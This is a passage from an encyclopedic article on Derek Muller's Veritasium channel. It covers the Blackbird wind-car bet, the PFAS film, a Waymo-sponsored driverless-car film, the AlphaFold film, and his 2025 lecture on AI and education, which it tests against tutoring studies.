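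According to Glasp's *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong* (2021), a machine-made summary of the follow-up video, Kusenko had raised the wind gradient (wind blows harder higher above the ground) as another possible explanation. The treadmill test ruled this out because there is no wind gradient indoors, and there are no gusts.

Kusenko paid after three weeks of argument, and Muller thanked him on YouTube for changing his mind in light of the evidence. But according to the Business Insider article that ScienceAlert republished, Kusenko accepted that Blackbird could go slightly faster than the wind only for short periods, and still put this down to gusts. Cavallaro said Kusenko had "conceded on a technicality" and offered him another $10,000 bet. Muller admitted that the outcome was "not as clean as I'd hoped".

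So the best reasons to believe the claim are the physics and the treadmill test, not Kusenko's payment. Earlier work also supports it, and the references for Veritasium's *A Physics Prof Bet Me $10,000 I'm Wrong* include a 1969 paper on going faster than the wind and a 2009 analysis by Mark Drela, who helped Muller check the physics for this second video.

Muller admitted in the follow-up that he could have explained the car better the first time. He also told Business Insider that he hadn't understood how it worked when he went to drive it. His own research suggests that viewers who are sure something is impossible need to hear what is wrong with their reasoning. Even after the second video, many commenters agreed with Kusenko. Muller gave the winnings away as prizes in a science communication contest.

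### The PFAS film

*How One Company Secretly Poisoned the Planet* came out on 14 May 2025, two years after the sale, and runs for nearly an hour. It is about PFAS (perfluoroalkyl and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of long-lasting chemicals in products such as nonstick pans, waterproof clothes and stain-resistant carpets. Gregor Čavlović, a Veritasium director, came across them while researching an earlier project. He directed the film and co-wrote it with Muller.

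The credits show how much the channel had changed. The 2021 wager video lists six people, with Muller as writer and editor. *How One Company Secretly Poisoned The Planet* lists 25, including four researchers, three animators and three illustrators.

The film opens with the question of why fridges were killing people in Chicago in 1929, then covers the invention of Teflon. It then follows Earl Tennant, a West Virginia farmer who watched more than 150 of his cows die, and Robert Bilott, the lawyer who read 60,000 corporate documents to find out what the chemical industry knew. Much of this was already public through Bilott's book and the 2019 feature film *Dark Waters*. Veritasium added a long explanation of the chemistry and a test of Muller's blood.

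Muller's blood had twice the US average level of one PFAS chemical and six times the average of another. His combined total was close to the level at which American health advisers recommend screening for related diseases. He and Čavlović worked out that tap water from around Los Angeles could have been enough to explain these levels. Other sources are possible, and a single blood test can't show whether the chemicals have harmed him.

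The film's publicity was less careful. Its description calls the story "the biggest chemical cover up in history", but Čavlović told Scientific American that research on PFAS was still young and scarce. The title also blames one company, although the film covers a wider industry.

The film got almost three million views within a day and set a channel record for first-day hours watched. By coincidence, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the same day that it was rolling back limits on PFAS in drinking water. The film had described those limits as under threat.

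The film later won a Gold Award for in-depth video in the AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Awards, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Kavli Foundation's *2025 AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award Winners Named* lists Čavlović first, followed by Muller and the executive producer Zoe Heron. Science journalists judge these awards, so the prize is better evidence of the quality of the reporting than the audience figures are. It also counts, at least for this film, against the prediction that investor ownership would turn the channel into slop.

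## Artificial intelligence in his videos and lectures

Muller first covered artificial intelligence in science videos about driverless cars, computer chips and proteins. In April 2025 he gave a lecture on whether AI will change how people learn, a question closer to the subject of his doctorate.

### The Waymo film

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sponsored Veritasium's *Why You Should Want Driverless Cars On Roads Now*, released on 23 July 2021. Muller tries the company's taxi service in Arizona, interviews its staff and argues that its cars are already safer than the average human driver. The cars were at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, so they needed no human backup but worked only in certain areas and conditions.

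The video's description disclosed the sponsorship and said that Waymo had given access to its technology and personnel. Two days later, Fourmilab's *The Case for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) pointed out that the safety argument was the one in Waymo's report from that February, and that it was "far from a unanimous opinion".

In the United States, a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. At the time, Waymo's cars had covered far too few miles without a human driver to show whether their death rate was lower.

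The YouTuber Tom Nicholas attacked the film that autumn in *Veritasium: A Story of YouTube Propaganda*. Muller seems to have replied in a long comment, which a user copied into a Chinese-language forum thread, rebecca's *Veritasium 被指传播 Misinformation* (2021). The copy is unsigned, but the writer speaks as the film's maker. He complains that he warned Nicholas by email about factual errors and that Nicholas published them anyway.

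One dispute was over the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013. The reply accuses Nicholas of cherry-picking a quotation so that US investigators seemed to blame automation, and it quotes the finding in their report that the crew had mismanaged the descent. But the reply leaves out that the investigators also listed the complexity of the plane's automatic systems as a contributing factor.

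The reply's best evidence is a study that recreated 72 real fatal crashes in simulation and found that Waymo's software would have avoided or softened almost all of them. The reply calls this "an academic paper" without mentioning that Waymo's own researchers wrote it. A simulation of past crashes also can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

Another argument was that if cars were parked 90% of the time instead of 95%, each would be in use twice as much, so half as many could do the same driving. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that people can spread their journeys over the day. Many want a car at rush hour, when sharing is hardest.

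The writer said he liked public transport and cycling and believed computers would make roads safer, adding, "No one has to pay me to tell you that." He may well have been sincere, but Waymo had supplied the cars, the staff he interviewed and the main safety report, so viewers had good reason to want a second opinion.

The film's main claim has held up better than the evidence it gave. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) reported that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This is again the company's own analysis, but it uses data from real driving. By June 2026 Waymo was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week.

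### Analogue chips and prediction

In March 2022 Veritasium released *Future Computers Will Be Radically Different*, about a possible return of analogue computers, which represent numbers with physical quantities such as voltage instead of ones and zeros. The film covers the history of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and includes a visit to Mythic, a Texas start-up that was building analogue chips to run them.

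A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by connection strengths, or weights, and adding up the results. A digital chip has to keep fetching those weights from memory, which costs time and energy. Mythic stored each weight in a memory cell as an electrical conductance *G*. Applying a voltage *V* to the cell produces a current *GV*, by Ohm's law, and when many cells feed the same wire their currents add:

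*I* = *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + *G*₃*V*₃ + …

The wire therefore does the multiplication and the addition at once. The results are slightly imprecise, but usually accurate enough for a network to decide whether a picture shows a cat. According to the film, Mythic's chip could do 25 trillion operations a second on about three watts. Although the physics was sound, the business was risky, and Mythic ran out of money later that year. New investors revived it in 2023.

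The 2025 film *The Strange Math That Predicts (Almost) Anything* covers what Veritasium describes as a Russian feud that led to modern prediction algorithms. The feud involved the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied sequences in which the chance of the next item depends on the current one. He tested the idea by counting vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*.

### The AlphaFold film

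Veritasium's most enthusiastic film about AI is *AlphaFold - The Most Useful Thing AI Has Ever Done*. It came out on 10 February 2025, and Glasp's *AlphaFold* (2025) recorded 10.5 million views. The film opens with the question of whether problems as different as climate change, disease and plastic waste could have the same tiny solution, and the narrator says he is inclined to think so.

The solution he has in mind concerns proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take years. Computing it by brute force is hopeless, a point known as Levinthal's paradox, which is among the film's references. If each link in a 100-link chain can take just three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion a second would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds,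 and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold 2, built by Google DeepMind, learned from known structures instead. It compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, combines this information into a table of how the positions relate to each other. A "structure module" then turns the table into a three-dimensional shape. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

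The film then covers the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and RFdiffusion, a program from David Baker's laboratory that designs new proteins. *The Most Useful Thing AI Has Ever Done* (2025), a short review by the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes, praises the film's clarity and highlights its claim that people would benefit from these advances for decades even if AI never improved again.

That claim is reasonable, but predicting a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug or a plastic-eating enzyme. AlphaFold 2 gives a protein's likely final structure but much less information about how it folds or moves. One of the film's references has a more measured title, *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*.

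A web-hosting company sponsored Veritasium's *AlphaFold* (2025), but the credits show that DeepMind's studio staff helped film the interview with John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, and that DeepMind employees helped with some of the animation and imagery. DeepMind's role was much smaller than Waymo's, and independent scientists had already tested AlphaFold's predictions at CASP.

Of these films, the one on Waymo comes closest to a position on AI policy, since Muller argues in it for allowing driverless cars on the roads. In the 2025 lecture, he talked about schools and didn't discuss how governments should regulate AI or whether advanced systems could be dangerous.

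### The Perimeter lecture

Muller spoke on 7 April 2025 at the Perimeter Institute, a centre for theoretical physics in Waterloo, Ontario, during a week of workshops on AI and physics. He admitted at the start that he had wanted to "shoehorn AI into this talk a little bit", because his real interest was education.

He began with a clip of an AI tutor helping a boy find the longest side of a triangle. He called it impressive but said people had been promising a revolution in education for a century. In 1922 Thomas Edison predicted that films would largely replace textbooks. In the 1930s people expected radio to bring one expert to a thousand classrooms. In the 1950s researchers found that students learned about as much from a lecture on closed-circuit television as from the same lecture live. In the 1980s children learned to program a turtle on a screen, but they learned little else from it.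 Videodiscs came next, and then, around 2012, free online university courses.

Muller explained why none of this had transformed schools by describing how people think. He showed a clip in which he tells passers-by that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. They answer in unison that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

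The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed such mistakes to two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and it supplies "10 cents" before anyone has done a calculation. System 2 is slow and takes effort. It could catch the mistake, but people often don't bother to use it.

System 2 can also hold very little information at once. A 1956 paper put the limit of working memory at about seven items, and later research lowered the estimate to about four. Muller demonstrated the strain by filming a friend's eye in close-up. The pupil widened as the friend memorised digits and added one to each.

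Experts get round the limit by chunking, or treating several pieces of information as one. The digits 5, 4, 9 and 1 are four things to remember, but reversed they can be remembered as one, the year 1945. In the study that Muller used to show this, chess players looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. A beginner placed about four pieces correctly and a master about 16. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

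Muller concluded that there is "no general thinking skill", only large webs of long-term memory that people build in particular subjects. They build these webs through effortful practice, his term for repeated, deliberate work on a skill, including failure, until it becomes automatic. A harpist he knows, for example, plays a new piece so slowly that she can think about every finger. Beginners need help, which the teacher should gradually take away. He compared such help to satellite navigation, which gets drivers to their destination but leaves them unable to find the way back without it.

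### What he wants from AI and what he fears

Muller thought AI could be very good at giving feedback. A harpist hears a wrong note at once, but a student who makes a mistake in an essay may wait a week to find out. AI could also give hints, or ask a student 50 questions about a period of Canadian history. He didn't mind people using it to look things up as long as the answers were reliable, since he saw no benefit in a slower search.

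He mainly feared that students would let AI do the practice for them. He had four children, the eldest aged eight, and wondered whether they would ever write a hundred essays if a machine could do it. He said that you should "suck" at the beginning and keep going.

He proposed that schools should have some writing with AI and some without, just as his own school exams had a part with calculators and a part without. Younger pupils in particular would need hours of writing in class. A teaching assistant in the audience said that his quantum mechanics students had done well on their assignments and terribly on the midterm, and he suspected they had used ChatGPT. Muller suggested that students should do assignments under exam conditions too, perhaps in "an AI isolation booth". The man objected that one advanced physics problem can take an hour. Muller agreed that this was difficult and offered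 no solution, beyond saying that students who hadn't learned the material shouldn't graduate.

He also thought technology companies had misunderstood the problem. Students have long had access to information in books, but most of them need a teacher and classmates to make them use it. He compared teachers to personal trainers, saying, "The world is full of heavy objects, and yet most people are not ripped." He said schools might already have found the best method, which was a room with other learners, a teacher and time to talk.

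Someone asked Muller how a teacher could have a personal connection with 100 students. He answered, "How do you scale a plumber?" and said that you don't, you just have lots of them. School of the Unconformed's *Learning, Fast and Slow*, an account by two people who were there, calls this answer one of the highlights of the evening. The two writers had expected him to cheer for AI. They found that several teachers in the audience were relieved by his message, and that Ashley McCarl Palmer, a teacher in residence at the Perimeter Institute, was grateful for it.

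### Testing the argument

The weakest evidence in the lecture was about fonts. Muller said that about 90% of people get at least one of three questions like the bat-and-ball problem wrong, but that this fell to 35% when researchers printed the test in a hard-to-read font. He said the difficulty had activated System 2. These numbers come from a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues on only 40 Princeton students. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

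That result had been public for ten years when Muller spoke. He told the same audience that much education research "does not hold up to scrutiny", and this was a good example. But his case for practice doesn't depend on it, and he had said he wasn't recommending confusing materials as a strategy.

The chess study's findings have held up better, even though the 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon had just three players: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In later studies with more players, masters kept a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. This fits Muller's account of chunking.

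The chess study doesn't prove that no general thinking skill exists. It tested memory for chess positions, and a person could have a poor memory for random boards and still be good at checking an argument. Muller said that people should learn to recognise when they need System 2. If someone can learn to pause over the bat-and-ball problem, and then over a misleading advertisement, that skill seems to carry over at least a little.

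Muller's account of earlier inventions that failed to revolutionise education is a good reason for scepticism about AI. But unlike film and most of the others, an AI tutor can tell a student which step she got wrong. This matters for his own theory, because he had named immediate feedback as one of the things practice requires.

He came close to conceding this when someone asked whether friendship with a humanlike AI would count as social contact. He mentioned the "two sigma effect", a claim from the 1980s that students with a personal tutor score two standard deviations above those in an ordinary class. He said an artificial tutor that felt human enough to reproduce that effect might be really powerful.

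Two standard deviations is probably far too high. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, put the effect of human tutors at about 0.79 and that of computer tutors that checked each step of a student's work at 0.76. Those programs predated modern AI and didn't seem human at all, so a tutor may not need to be a convincing companion to be useful.

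In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with something close to Muller's ideal classroom. They studied 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. For one lesson, half of the students worked at home with the AI tutor while the others solved problems in groups in class, with help from instructors. The two halves swapped the next week. The median learning gain was more than twice as large with the AI tutor, and students typically spent 49 minutes with it, compared with 60 in class.

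This is strong evidence against the idea that a classroom is always the best place to learn. However, the researchers had written the tutor's solutions in advance and told it to go one step at a time without giving away the whole answer, so students still had to do the work. The students were also enrolled in a demanding course with deadlines and grades, so the AI didn't have to persuade them to turn up, which Muller thought was the most important part of a teacher's job. The test came straight after each lesson, as in Muller's 2008 experiment, so it couldn't show how much students would remember later.

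A larger trial in a Turkish high school supports his fear. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics. Some had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot, and some had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help.

| Practice with | Score during practice, compared with books and notes | Score on a later exam without AI |
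|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the answer. They did better while they had it but worse after it was taken away, much like Muller's driver without satellite navigation. The hints prevented this harm, but pupils who received them did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

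Both trials used GPT-4, a 2023 model that current ones far surpass. A better model could give more accurate feedback and also do more of a student's homework. The trials suggest the outcome depends heavily on whether the tutor makes students think for themselves, which is consistent with Muller's view of practice. They give less support to his prediction that no technology will ever revolutionise education.

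### AI in his own work

Muller used AI to make the picture of the bat and ball in his lecture because, he told the audience, he can't draw. He said he hadn't explored AI much for his videos and felt that the poor AI material online had tainted it. But he could imagine making something "really incredible" with it, and he promised to experiment and let viewers judge the results.

In December 2025, Muller announced that Veritasium used no AI-generated animation and that artists drew every frame by hand, according to a machine-made summary of the announcement. Tubefilter reported an "unequivocal 'no'" to the question of whether Veritasium would follow other channels into generative AI. Neither account covers whether the team uses AI for less visible work such as research or translation.

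The channel doesn't seem to have made AI a major subject since then either. Summify lists 18 Veritasium videos from January to 25 July 2026, on topics including asbestos, antimatter and Google Maps, and none of the titles mentions AI.
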